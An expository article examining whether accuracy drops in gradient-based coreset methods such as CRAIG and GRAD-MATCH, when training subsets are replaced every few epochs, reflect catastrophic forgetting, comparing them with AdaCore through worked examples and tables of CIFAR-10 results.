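# Forgetting in neural networks whose training subset is repeatedly replaced

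## Training on a subset that keeps changing

A neural network normally learns from its whole training dataset, passing over it dozens or hundreds of times. To save computation, some methods train the network on a small part of the dataset, typically 1 to 30 per cent, and replace it with another part every few passes. Pooladzandi, Davini and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Adaptive Second Order Coresets for Data-efficient Machine Learning*, reported that accuracy fell at each change of subset under rules that choose examples by gradient alone, but rose smoothly under a rule that also uses curvature. They called the falls catastrophic forgetting, a term that comes from work on networks that move on to a new task. The term may not fit here, because the task and the dataset stay the same.

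### Gradient descent, and why anyone would use less data

A network that classifies images is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. For each training example, a loss measures how far the network's output lies from the correct label, and training looks for weights that make the total loss small. The gradient guides this search. It is a list with one number per weight, giving how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

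w_new = w − η·g

Here w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the step size, or learning rate. The procedure then recomputes the gradient at the new weights and repeats.

The exact gradient is a sum over every example, so a single step requires a full pass through the data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a mini-batch, a small random group of examples, and takes a step after each mini-batch. An epoch is one pass through the training set. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so an epoch with mini-batches of 128 takes 391 steps. With a tenth of the images, an epoch takes about 40 steps.

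Developers train on subsets to save resources. In *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature*, a survey of the field, Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025) list reductions in computing time, memory, energy and carbon emissions among the benefits of smaller training sets. Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *GRAD-MATCH*, add that developers usually train a model many times to tune its settings, using more time and energy with each run. On CIFAR-10, the strongest version of their method was 7 times faster than full training when it used 10 per cent subsets, with a 2.8 per cent loss of accuracy. With 30 per cent subsets, it was 3 times faster and lost 0.9 per cent. These timings include choosing the subsets, which is presumably part of why using a tenth of the data did not make training 10 times faster. This version also starts with some epochs on the full dataset,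 so the figures do not describe training on subsets alone.

Choosing one subset at the start and keeping it would take even less computation, and this can work for some simple models, such as logistic regression. *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* (Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec, 2019) shows how to pick a single subset before training, with a bound on its error at all the weights the model might pass through. The paper has no such bound for deep networks, where the gradient of each example can change a great deal after a few updates, so the subset has to change as the weights do.

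### The loop

The subsets are coresets, which are small, usually weighted subsets chosen so that training on them approximates training on all the data. The subset size S is the percentage of the full dataset in each subset, and the reselection interval R is the number of epochs spent training on one subset before choosing the next. Subset reselection works as follows.

1. Score every example in the full dataset at the network's current weights. In gradient-based methods the score is the example's own gradient, usually for the last layer only, because the full gradient has too many entries to compute and store for each image.
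2. Select S per cent of the examples, so that their weighted gradients add up to something close to the gradient of the full dataset. Finding the best subset exactly is infeasible, so the algorithms build it greedily, adding one example at a time.
3. Weight each selected example. In CRAIG, the method of Mirzasoleiman and colleagues, the weight is the number of examples in the full dataset whose gradients lie closest to this one's. An image that represents 40 examples, itself included, counts 40 times. GRAD-MATCH fits the weights numerically and penalises large ones.
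4. Train for R epochs with mini-batch SGD on the subset alone, multiplying each example's gradient by its weight.
5. Reselect: discard the subset and its weights, and go back to step 1 with the network as it now stands.

A theorem by Killamsetty and colleagues gives the reason for matching gradients. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, it bounds the gap between the best loss reached and the lowest possible loss. One part of the bound shrinks with more training. The other part increases with the average mismatch between the subset's weighted gradient and the full gradient, and more training does not remove it. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so the theorem motivates gradient matching for them but does not guarantee the bound.

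A small R limits the mismatch but repeats the computationally intensive steps 1 to 3 more often. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues reselected every epoch or every 5 epochs, with subsets of 1 to 20 per cent. Killamsetty and colleagues compared intervals of 5, 10 and 20 epochs on CIFAR-100. Training on a 10 per cent subset with R = 20 was about as accurate as training on a 5 per cent subset with R = 5 and took less time, so they used R = 20 as their standard. *KAKURENBO* (2023), which describes a rival method, argues that infrequent selection limits what a network can learn because it sees only the same few examples until the next selection.

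### Curvature, and two meanings of "first-order"

The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current weights, but it doesn't show how far that slope extends. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, does show this because it measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move.

Pooladzandi and colleagues point out that examples with similar gradients can have very different curvature, so a subset that matches the full gradient now may stop matching it after a few updates. Suppose a model has one weight w and two training examples, with losses ½(w − 1)² and 5(w − 0.1)². At w = 0 both gradients are −1, so a rule that compares gradients may drop the second example and give the first a weight of 2. If training then moves w to 0.2, the gradients become −0.8 and +1, which sum to +0.2. The subset's estimate is 2 × (−0.8) = −1.6, which has the wrong sign. The second derivatives, 1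 and 10, would have distinguished the two examples from the start.

"First-order" means using gradients without the Hessian, and researchers use the term for two parts of the procedure. First-order selection happens in step 2 of the loop. For example, CRAIG searches for a small weighted subset whose summed gradient is within a tolerance of the full gradient. A first-order optimiser is used in step 4. The simplest is SGD, which updates the network using only the formula w − η·g.

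Gradient matching and gradient descent both have versions that use curvature. AdaCore, the method of Pooladzandi and colleagues, multiplies gradients by the inverse of the Hessian before matching them, so that directions with small gradients still count. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian before taking a step. Neither is practical in exact form for a large network, because a million weights give a Hessian with a trillion entries, so AdaCore estimates only the diagonal.

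The rule for selecting a subset and the optimiser can be chosen independently. Pooladzandi and colleagues trained on CRAIG and AdaCore subsets with SGD, and again with AdaHessian, an optimiser that estimates curvature. In the experiment where accuracy fell at each new subset, they used SGD with momentum throughout and varied only the selection rule, so the claim that "first-order methods" forget is about the selection rule rather than the optimiser.

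### Forgetting within a single dataset

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. Aleixo, Colonna and colleagues (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Learning*, credit the first observation to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who in 1989 trained a small network to add one to single digits and then to add two. They found that even one round of training on adding two spoiled the network's answers for adding one.

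Aleixo and colleagues describe the problem as one of overlapping sets. Some weight settings solve the first task, some solve the second, and a network that keeps both skills must have weights in the overlap. Two subsets of one dataset almost certainly have such an overlap, because ordinary training on all the data finds weights that classify nearly all of both correctly. A network that forgets the earlier subset therefore still has the capacity for both, but its weights have moved out of the overlap, which training on the new subset alone does nothing to prevent.

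Networks also forget examples during ordinary training. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, defined a forgetting event as the network misclassifying an example that it classified correctly at the previous step. Checking every example after every step would take too much computation, so they checked each one only when it came up in a mini-batch. Their counts are therefore minimums. They called an example unforgettable if the network learnt it at some point and never got it wrong again.

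Toneva and colleagues found that 91.7 per cent of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were unforgettable in all five of their runs, compared with 31.3 per cent in CIFAR-10. Each of the remaining CIFAR-10 images was forgotten or never learnt in at least one run, and the network forgot some of them repeatedly. Chance does not explain this repeated forgetting well, because examples underwent at most two forgetting events when the researchers replaced the real updates with shuffled ones of similar size. Bad training does not explain it either, since the CIFAR-10 network ended with a test error of only 3.99 per cent.

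A network forgets some examples even when it sees all the data in every epoch, so forgetting after a change of subset is of interest only if it exceeds that background rate. The experiments that showed this also help explain why training on a subset works. Toneva and colleagues removed the 30 per cent of CIFAR-10 that the network forgot least, retrained from scratch, and got about the same test accuracy.

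### Measuring a drop

Accuracy on the previous subset directly measures forgetting after a change of subset. It is the share of the old examples that the network still classifies correctly after it starts training on the new subset. Accuracy on held-out test data, which the network never trains on, measures how useful the network is. For either measure, the depth of the drop is the accuracy just before the change minus the lowest accuracy after it, and the recovery time is how long accuracy takes to regain its earlier level, if it ever does. A network at 70 per cent before the change, 62 at its worst and 70 again three epochs later has a drop of 8 points and a recovery time of three epochs. Measuring accuracy only once per epoch can badly understate the depth, because a low point that lasts ten steps may fall between two measurements. A fall followed by full or partial recovery is a transient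 drop. Researchers in continual learning, where tasks arrive one after another, call it the stability gap, and have found it even with full replay, which mixes all the old data into the new training.

A dip in test accuracy does not prove that the network forgot the earlier subset. If the new subset contains a few examples with very large weights, the first steps after the change will be large and in poor directions, and accuracy may fall on everything, including images the network has never trained on. Batch normalisation, a component of many image networks, could also cause the dip. It keeps running averages of the signals passing through it and uses them at test time, and a new subset with slightly different statistics could disturb these averages. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) note in their survey, *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, that re-estimating the averages can measurably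 shift a network's performance.

A network can also forget training images without any change in its test accuracy. After 20 epochs on 5,000 images, it might classify 99 per cent of them correctly and score 70 per cent on the test set. If its accuracy on those images then fell to 75 per cent, it would have forgotten about a quarter of them, but its test accuracy might still be 70 per cent.

Toneva and colleagues split 10,000 random CIFAR-10 images into two halves and trained a network on the halves in turn for 20 epochs each, while measuring accuracy on both. The network partly forgot the half it was not being trained on, which they found somewhat surprising because both halves came from the same distribution. They then repeated the experiment with one half made up of unforgettable images and the other of images with at least one forgetting event. Accuracy on the forgettable half fell much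 more when it was out of use than accuracy on the unforgettable half, which fell very little.

Each half is the size of a 10 per cent subset, and the interval corresponds to R = 20, so this setup comes close to subset reselection, except that the images are unweighted and each half is certain to be used again. Another curve, for training images in neither half, would have helped to separate forgetting from general disturbance, because forgetting should affect the old subset more than images the network has never used.

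### Between SGD and sequential training

Training methods differ in how often the data change. Toneva and colleagues suggest treating each mini-batch in SGD as a small task of its own, which puts ordinary training at one end of a scale, with new examples at every step. *GRAFT* (2025) is close to that end, since it selects examples within each mini-batch. With S = 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 and mini-batches of 128, the subset changes after about 40 steps if it is reselected every epoch, and after about 800 if it is reselected every 20 epochs (R = 20). Sequential training is at the other end, since the network converges on one body of data before it is trained on the next.

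Momentum, a running average of past gradients that most users of SGD add, is at the short end of this scale. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis give a formula by which a gradient's influence halves in about seven steps at the common momentum setting of 0.9. The old subset's gradients therefore disappear from the optimiser almost immediately and could not by themselves keep accuracy low for whole epochs.

Time out of the subset may not by itself explain much of the forgetting either. In ordinary training that shuffles the data each epoch, an average of 391 steps pass before a CIFAR-10 image is used again. For an image dropped from a 10 per cent subset with R = 20, the gap is at least 800 steps, about twice as long. The bigger difference is in what the network trains on during the gap. Ordinary training goes through the rest of the 50,000 images, while training with reselection repeats the same 5,000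 images 20 times.

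## CIFAR-10 subsets chosen by gradient and replaced every 20 epochs

Pooladzandi and colleagues base their claim about catastrophic forgetting on one figure in their paper's appendix. They trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on subsets containing 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, replaced every 20 epochs. Accuracy fell at each replacement with subsets from CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH, but rose smoothly with subsets from AdaCore. AdaCore's use of curvature may explain the difference, but AdaCore also averages its estimates over time and reselects the same images more often than CRAIG does, and either of these could make each replacement less disruptive.

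### How the gradient-based methods choose

CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH have the same objective. Let g be the gradient of the full dataset, g_j the gradient of example j, and γ_j the weight of example j in the coreset C. The aim is to find the smallest C, with weights of zero or more, for which

‖g − Σ_{j in C} γ_j g_j‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the left side is the size of the mismatch between the full gradient and the coreset's estimate of it, and ε is the largest mismatch allowed. Experimenters usually fix the size of C and make the mismatch as small as they can.

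CRAIG minimises an upper bound on the mismatch. It assigns every example in the dataset to the selected example with the most similar gradient, and the mismatch cannot exceed the total distance between examples and their representatives:

‖g − Σ_{j in C} γ_j g_j‖ ≤ Σ_i min_{j in C} ‖g_i − g_j‖

Making the right side small is a facility location problem, like placing a few warehouses so that every customer is near one. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues solve it greedily, each time adding the example that reduces the total distance most. For a fixed subset size, this achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible reduction. Suppose five examples have the one-number gradients 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 1, and the coreset holds two. The algorithm picks one of the zeros and then the 1. The zero gets a weight of 4, because it represents all three zeros and the 0.1, and the 1 gets a weight of 1. The estimated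 gradient is therefore 1, while the true sum is 1.1.

For a network that outputs class probabilities, the gradient CRAIG compares is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. If the network gives a photograph of a cat 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for frog, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). This takes little computation because it doesn't require backpropagation. Once the network classifies an image correctly and confidently, the gradient is close to zero whatever the image looks like. Thousands of learnt images in a class can end up with nearly the same gradient, and CRAIG may then represent them with a handful of images that have very large weights.

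GRAD-MATCH uses orthogonal matching pursuit to minimise the gradient mismatch itself plus λ‖γ‖², a penalty on large weights. The algorithm starts with an empty subset, adds the example whose gradient best aligns with the part of the full gradient not yet matched, refits all the weights, and repeats. Killamsetty and colleagues needed the penalty because they selected a new subset only every 20 epochs, and without it the fit could put large weights on individual examples. On 10 per cent subsets of CIFAR-10, accuracy was poor with λ = 0, and they settled on λ = 0.5. Pooladzandi and colleagues add that the algorithm may return as little as 0.1 per cent of the intended number of examples, in which case random examples make up the rest.

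GLISTER aims for a low loss on a held-out validation set instead of a close match to the training gradient. In *GLISTER*, Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues describe this as two nested problems. The inner problem trains the network on a candidate subset, and the outer one finds the candidate whose trained network does best on the validation set. Training a network for every candidate would take far too long, so they replace the inner training with a single gradient step and estimate its effect with a linear approximation. In effect, the method picks examples whose gradients point the same way as the validation gradient, without weighting them. Moser and colleagues accordingly class GLISTER as a bilevel method, separate from the gradient-matching methods CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH. Killamsetty and colleagues also replaced the subset every 20 epochs. They tried intervals of 35 and 50 on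 a small DNA dataset, but accuracy was lower.

### AdaCore, step by step

AdaCore uses CRAIG's facility location algorithm on different vectors. Its objective is to find the smallest C for which

‖H⁻¹g − Σ_{j in C} γ_j H_j⁻¹ g_j‖ ≤ ε

Here H is the Hessian of the full dataset's loss and H_j is the Hessian of example j's loss. Multiplying a gradient by an inverse Hessian is called preconditioning.

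1. Compute a last-layer gradient for every example, as CRAIG does.
2. Estimate the diagonal of the Hessian with Hutchinson's method. Draw a random vector z whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, compute Hz, and multiply the result by z entry by entry. The average over many draws is the diagonal. This works because entry k of the product contains H_kk times z_k², which is always 1, while every other term contains z_k z_l, which averages to zero. Backpropagation can compute Hz without ever forming H.
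3. Smooth the gradients and the curvature estimates with exponential averages, in which recent values count most. For curvature, AdaCore averages the squares of the diagonal entries and takes the square root.
4. Divide each entry of the smoothed gradient by the matching entry of the smoothed diagonal.
5. Run the greedy facility location algorithm on the resulting vectors, one class at a time.
6. Weight the selected examples by CRAIG's rule and train on them.

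Preconditioning can separate examples that CRAIG would group together. The gradients (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) are almost identical by ordinary distance. If the curvature is 100 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second, dividing each component by its curvature gives (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1), which point in nearly opposite directions.

It is unclear whether step 4 divides each gradient by that example's own curvature or by a shared average. The objective has a separate Hessian for each example, but Pooladzandi and colleagues describe estimating the expected Hessian diagonal over the training data, using batches of 64 examples. The two examples from earlier both have gradients of −1, but their second derivatives are 1 and 10. Dividing each gradient by its own second derivative gives −1 and −0.1, whereas dividing both by the average, 5.5, gives −0.18 for each and makes the examples look the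 same. If AdaCore uses a shared diagonal in practice, it corrects for uneven scale across directions but cannot distinguish examples with equal gradients and unequal curvature.

The smoothing in step 3 also accounts for part of AdaCore's advantage. Pooladzandi and colleagues tested this with ResNet-20 on 1 per cent subsets of CIFAR-10, replaced every epoch. AdaCore's accuracy was 51.5 per cent without smoothing, 53.2 with smoothed gradients, 54.4 with smoothed curvature and 55.4 with both, compared with 43.6 for CRAIG. Smoothing therefore contributed about 4 points of AdaCore's 12-point lead over CRAIG. Gradient smoothing requires no second derivatives and could be added to CRAIG.

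### The accuracy curves

The appendix figure compares AdaCore, CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH, all using 64-number gradients from the end of the network. With mini-batches of 256, a subset of 5,000 images takes 20 steps per epoch, or 400 steps before it is replaced. If the runs lasted 200 epochs, as most in the paper did, each network trained on ten subsets. Pooladzandi and colleagues write that the first-order methods "succumb to catastrophic forgetting each time a new subset is chosen". They don't report how far accuracy fell or how long it took to recover.

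The figure shows test accuracy for one network with one combination of S and R. It does not show accuracy on the subset the network has just stopped training on, so it can't show whether the network forgot those images or got worse at everything.

It also has no curve for random selection, which would probably be the most useful addition. Random selection uses neither gradients nor curvature and weights all examples equally. If accuracy under random selection also fell every 20 epochs, replacing the images would be enough to cause a drop. If it rose smoothly, the cause would have to be specific to the subsets that CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH choose.

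The learning rate schedule also makes the effect of each subset change harder to isolate. In these experiments the rate rises from zero to 0.1 over the first 20 epochs, then falls to a tenth of its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. The first subset change therefore happens when the rate is at its peak. The change at epoch 100 coincides with a cut in the rate, which often raises accuracy sharply even without a new subset. By the last two changes, at epochs 160 and 180, the rate is a hundredth of its peak, so the network can't move far from what it has learnt. Final accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far accuracy fell after the earlier changes.

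### Three reasons why gradient-only subsets might fail

Pooladzandi and colleagues give three reasons why first-order coresets perform poorly, and the reasons do not explain a sudden fall equally well.

Gradients are often much larger in some directions than in others, so a subset can match the full gradient closely in those directions and badly in the rest. This mismatch would make training worse for as long as it lasted, but it would not obviously make accuracy fall at the moment a new subset arrives.

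Examples with equal gradients can also differ in curvature, so a subset that matches the full gradient when it is selected can match it less well as the weights change. This doesn't directly explain the timing of the forgetting either, because accuracy falls just after selection, when the new subset should match the full gradient best. The effect would have to be indirect. During 400 steps on an increasingly unrepresentative subset, the network might settle on weights that suit only those images, and training on the next subset would then move it away from those weights. AdaCore's convergence theorems don't rule this out at R = 20, because they assume that the mismatch stays below ε at every step, whereas the procedure controls it only at selection, once every 400 steps.

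The remaining reason is that gradient-only methods choose a few representative examples and give them large weights. This reason fits the timing best, and Pooladzandi and colleagues cite the figure specifically as evidence for it. CRAIG's weights add up to the size of the dataset, so with S = 10 per cent they average 10, but they can be very uneven. Suppose ten images represent a hundred, nine of them with a weight of 1 and the last with a weight of 91. If their gradients are about equally long, the last image contributes about ten times as much as the other nine combined. When a new subset includes a heavily weighted image that the network gets wrong, the first few steps will mostly fit that image.

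GRAD-MATCH uses no Hessian, and its poor results without its weight penalty support this explanation. But GRAD-MATCH's accuracy also fell in the figure. If Pooladzandi and colleagues ran it with the usual penalty, the penalty was not enough to prevent the drop.

They also varied the mini-batch size, using ResNet-18, a larger network, with 1 per cent subsets replaced every epoch:

| Test accuracy (%) | Batch of 512 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 128 |
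| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdaCore | 58.3 | 68.2 | 66.9 |
| CRAIG | 56.3 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| Random | 49.1 | 60.7 | 65.5 |

Smaller batches mean more steps per epoch. Random selection gained 16 points from the extra steps, while CRAIG gained only 2. Heavy weights would explain the difference, because a heavily weighted image in a small batch makes the step erratic, which could cancel the benefit of taking more steps. The table also shows that AdaCore's lead over random selection depends on the settings, falling from 9 points with batches of 512 to a little over 1 point with batches of 128.

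Pooladzandi and colleagues found that, at the end of training, the images AdaCore ranked highly were less forgettable than those CRAIG ranked highly. They conclude that AdaCore prevents catastrophic forgetting by keeping representatives of the easier groups of images in its subsets. Toneva and colleagues' experiment with two halves of a dataset suggests another explanation. Accuracy on unforgettable images fell very little while they were out of use, so a network would forget less after a subset was replaced if that subset contained more of them. However, Pooladzandi and colleagues compared AdaCore and CRAIG with subsets replaced every epoch, so the difference may not hold at R = 20.

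### Accuracy at other intervals and subset sizes

If changing the subset does lasting damage, the reselection interval should affect final accuracy. Pooladzandi and colleagues varied the interval using ResNet-18 and S = 1 per cent. They trained on a version of CIFAR-10 that kept 90 per cent of one class, 80 per cent of the next, and so on down to none of the last.

| Test accuracy (%) | R = 20 | R = 10 | R = 5 |
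| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdaCore | 57.3 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| CRAIG | 48.6 | 55.0 | 53.1 |
| GRAD-MATCH | 29.9 | 29.1 | 32.8 |
| GLISTER | 21.1 | 17.2 | 14.4 |
| Random | 54.7 | 54.6 | 54.6 |

With random selection, accuracy differs by no more than a tenth of a point between replacing the subset every 20 epochs (R = 20) and every 5 (R = 5). Over 200 epochs, the subset changes nine times at R = 20 and 39 times at R = 5, so the 30 extra changes did no visible lasting harm. But training at R = 5 also used about four times as many distinct images, and the benefit of the extra images could have hidden some harm from the changes.

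CRAIG did worst at the longest interval, where it was 6 points behind random selection, as one would expect if its subsets become outdated. But it did 2 points better at R = 10 than at R = 5, a difference larger than the standard deviation of either result, so its results did not worsen steadily as the interval grew. AdaCore was 2 to 3 points ahead of random selection at the two longer intervals and almost 6 ahead at R = 5.

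These runs also have few training steps for their number of epochs. The reduced dataset has 22,500 training images, so a 1 per cent subset contains 225, which is less than one mini-batch of 256, and each epoch is a single step. The network takes between 5 and 20 steps on each subset and about 200 in the whole run, compared with 400 on every subset in the experiment with the visible drops. The table therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a network has time to fit one subset closely before moving to the next.

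GRAD-MATCH and GLISTER fell so far below random selection that something other than forgetting is probably the cause. Moser and colleagues note that random selection tends to become suboptimal when it discards more than 90 per cent of the data. Here it discarded 99 per cent and still beat GRAD-MATCH and GLISTER at every interval, and CRAIG at two of the three. Killamsetty and colleagues also tested 1 per cent subsets, on MNIST, reselecting them every 20 epochs. GLISTER was slightly worse than random selection there too, at 93.1 per cent against 94.6, but GRAD-MATCH reached 99.0. GRAD-MATCH's poor results on the imbalanced CIFAR-10 may be due to that dataset or to how Pooladzandi and colleagues set up the method.

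AdaCore led CRAIG by more on the complete CIFAR-10, with ResNet-20 and subsets replaced every 20 epochs, than on the imbalanced version with ResNet-18. On the complete dataset, it scored 70.6 per cent against CRAIG's 58.5 with subsets of 10 per cent of the data, and 80.6 against 65.8 with subsets of 30 per cent. On the imbalanced version, the scores were 76.0 against 71.6 and 85.7 against 79.3.

The gap between AdaCore and CRAIG nearly closed on BDD100k, a collection of driving scenes that Pooladzandi and colleagues used for weather recognition. With S = 10 per cent and R = 20, AdaCore reached 74.3 per cent after 100 epochs, CRAIG 72.3 and random selection 65.5. CRAIG therefore beat random selection by 6.8 points at the same subset size and interval that produced the drops on CIFAR-10, so any forgetting when the subset changed did not cancel its advantage. Random selection reached 73.3 per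 cent when given 180 epochs.

### How often the same images return

Replacing the subset changes less of the training data when successive subsets share many images. Pooladzandi and colleagues do not report this overlap, but they report how much of the dataset each method used over the whole run. With S = 10 per cent and R = 20, AdaCore used 44.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 and CRAIG used 60.8 per cent.

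If the ten subsets used in 200 epochs were drawn independently at random, an image would have a 90 per cent chance of being left out of each one, and together they would use 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, of the dataset. For random 1 per cent subsets, the same formula predicts 18 per cent when they are replaced every 10 epochs, 33 per cent every 5 epochs and 87 per cent every epoch. Pooladzandi and colleagues report 18, 33.2 and 87 per cent. The match is less close for subsets replaced every 20 epochs, where the formula predicts 9.6 per cent and they report 8.

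These totals imply that, on average, about 61 per cent of the images in a new AdaCore subset had already appeared in an earlier one. The first subset held 10 per cent of the data, and the other nine together added 34.8 per cent, an average of 3.9 per cent each. Since each of those nine also held 10 per cent of the data, the remaining 6.1 per cent were repeats.

| R = 20, ten subsets | Share of dataset used (%) | Images in each replacement that the network had trained on before (%) |
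| --- | --- | --- |
| AdaCore, S = 10% | 44.8 | 61 |
| CRAIG, S = 10% | 60.8 | 44 |
| Independent draws, S = 10% | 65.1 | 39 |
| AdaCore, S = 30% | 74.6 | 83 |
| CRAIG, S = 30% | 90.9 | 77 |
| Independent draws, S = 30% | 97.2 | 75 |

CRAIG's subsets turn over almost as fast as random ones, and AdaCore's turn over noticeably more slowly. The slower turnover, rather than curvature, could explain part of the smooth curve. A network that has already learnt most of the incoming images will make smaller errors on them, and it has no chance to forget images that stay in the subset. How much turnover explains depends on when images return, because the network has trained recently only on those from the previous subset. The totals count an image as familiar even if it was last in a subset 100 epochs earlier.

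Pooladzandi and colleagues attribute the smooth curve to the greater diversity of AdaCore's selections. Although AdaCore used fewer distinct images than CRAIG overall, they argue that each of its subsets is more varied and represents the full dataset for longer, so it needs fewer new images later on. This explanation and the one based on overlap could both be true. One test would be to make CRAIG keep as many familiar images as AdaCore does and see whether its accuracy still falls. Overlap is a less convincing explanation of AdaCore's higher final accuracy, because using fewer distinct images would normally be a disadvantage.

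Results on MNIST suggest that the low overlap of gradient-matched subsets isn't limited to one set of experiments. Killamsetty and colleagues selected ten subsets, each containing 10 per cent of the training images. CRAIG never selected 36.8 per cent of the images and GRAD-MATCH never selected 36.1 per cent, compared with the 34.9 per cent that independent random draws would miss. GLISTER missed 45.9 per cent, so it selected the same images more often, even though it doesn't use curvature. A GLISTER curve on CIFAR-10 would therefore have been informative, but the figure in the AdaCore paper doesn't include one.

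### Using curvature in the optimiser instead

Pooladzandi and colleagues repeated one experiment with AdaHessian instead of SGD. They trained ResNet-20 on 1 per cent subsets of CIFAR-10 and replaced the subset every epoch. AdaHessian divides each weight's step by an estimate of the curvature of the loss in that weight's direction.

| Test accuracy (%) | SGD with momentum | AdaHessian |
| --- | --- | --- |
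| AdaCore | 55.4 | 60.2 |
| CRAIG | 43.6 | 59.5 |
| GRAD-MATCH | 49.4 | 57.5 |
| GLISTER | 38.6 | 37.5 |
| Random | 45.9 | 59.1 |

When the optimiser used curvature, AdaCore's lead over CRAIG shrank from 11.8 points to 0.7. CRAIG's result had a standard deviation of 2.8 points over three runs, so the remaining gap could easily be noise. All the selection methods except GLISTER gave similar results with this kind of optimiser.

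Switching to AdaHessian gained 16 points for CRAIG and 13 for random subsets, which have no heavy weights. Most of the improvement must therefore have a cause other than heavy weights, perhaps better progress in a run of only about 400 steps. AdaHessian could still limit the damage from a heavily weighted image, because multiplying an example's loss by 40 multiplies both its gradient and its Hessian by 40, leaving their ratio unchanged.

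The comparison weakens any general claim that selection must use second derivatives. It does not establish what causes the drops, because a subset replaced every epoch lasts only two steps here. The direct test would be to train on CRAIG subsets with AdaHessian at S = 10 per cent and R = 20 and see whether accuracy still falls at each subset change.

### The same methods in other hands

Killamsetty and colleagues obtained much better results from gradient-only selection at the same interval, R = 20, when they trained ResNet-18 for 300 epochs. CRAIG reached 87.5 per cent accuracy with S = 10 per cent and 92.5 with S = 30 per cent, compared with the 58.5 and 65.8 that Pooladzandi and colleagues reported for it with ResNet-20. GRAD-MATCH reached 90.9 and 91.9, GLISTER 91.9 and 93.6, and random selection 80.8 and 87.6. All of these ResNet-18 results are higher than AdaCore's with ResNet-20 at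 the same subset sizes.

The larger network and longer training must account for some of the difference. The learning rate may also contribute, since it started at 0.01 in these runs and at 0.1 in those of Pooladzandi and colleagues. An example's weight multiplies its gradient, so a weight of 100 at the lower rate changes the network about as much as a weight of 10 at the higher one. The drops on CIFAR-10 may depend on combining uneven weights with a high learning rate, and rerunning the experiment at 0.01 would be an easy way to test this.

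Killamsetty and colleagues do not report accuracy just before and after each subset change, so their results cannot show whether smaller drops occurred. They do plot test accuracy over time for 30 per cent subsets of CIFAR-100, where they describe fast convergence and do not mention any drops. However, those subsets are three times as large as the CIFAR-10 ones, so replacing them would probably have a milder effect.

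*Soft Random Sampling* (2023), a later paper on training with sampled data, describes AdaCore as more computationally demanding than CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH. It uses GRAD-MATCH as its baseline from this family, on the grounds that it is representative and had already outperformed CRAIG and GLISTER. That choice makes sense for comparing speed and final accuracy, but it means the paper doesn't test whether AdaCore's smooth curve can be reproduced.

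## How quickly a chosen subset stops matching the full data

A subset selected by gradient matches the full dataset less and less well as training changes the weights. Earlier methods therefore reselected on a fixed schedule. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) puts the usual interval at more than 15 epochs, which is about 600 steps for a 10 per cent subset of CIFAR-10 and mini-batches of 128. In *Towards Sustainable Learning*, Yang, Kang and Mirzasoleiman (2023) measured how far CRAIG's subsets drift within a single epoch, and designed CREST, which selects a new subset when the current one no longer matches the full data.

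Staleness is the gap between the subset's weighted gradient and the full gradient at the current weights. It differs from forgetting, since a subset can go stale while the network's accuracy keeps rising. Nearly all the measurements by Yang and colleagues are of staleness.

### Why matched gradients drift apart

Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the full dataset at the weights where selection took place, and let g_C and H_C be the weighted gradient and Hessian of the coreset. After training has moved the weights by δ, a Taylor expansion gives

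full gradient ≈ g + Hδ

coreset gradient ≈ g_C + H_Cδ

Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

error ≈ (g − g_C) + (H − H_C)δ

Gradient matching makes the first bracket small, but CRAIG and GRAD-MATCH do not control the second, so the error grows in proportion to how far the weights have moved and to the difference in curvature along that path. A coreset whose Hessian equaled the full data's would stay accurate until the weights had moved far enough for higher derivatives to matter.

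The one-weight model from earlier shows how fast this can happen. Its two examples have losses ½(w − 1)² and 5(w − 0.1)², and the coreset consists of the first example with a weight of 2. At w = 0 the coreset's gradient is exactly right. But the full second derivative is 11 and the coreset's is 2, so the error is 9 times the distance moved. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on the coreset goes as follows:

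| Step | w | Full gradient | Coreset gradient | Error | Full loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −2.00 | −2.00 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.60 | 1.80 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.96 | −1.28 | 3.24 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 3.37 | −1.02 | 4.39 | 0.88 |

The first step lowers the full loss, but every later step raises it, even though the coreset's own loss keeps falling. If training continues, w approaches 1, where the coreset's gradient is zero and the full loss is 4.05, more than seven times its starting value.

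### Gradient error, bias and variance on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on 10 per cent CRAIG subsets of CIFAR-10, selecting a new subset at the start of every epoch. Each subset lasted 39 steps, but they found that its gradient error could be very large after just a few steps, and that accuracy could be very poor. The subsets behind the drops in the AdaCore paper lasted 400 steps, so there was much more time for them to stop matching the full data.

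SGD uses only part of the subset at each step, so Yang and colleagues also measured the gradients of weighted mini-batches drawn from it. The bias is the distance between the average mini-batch gradient and the full gradient. The variance is how widely individual mini-batch gradients scatter around the full gradient. Both could be very large for CRAIG.

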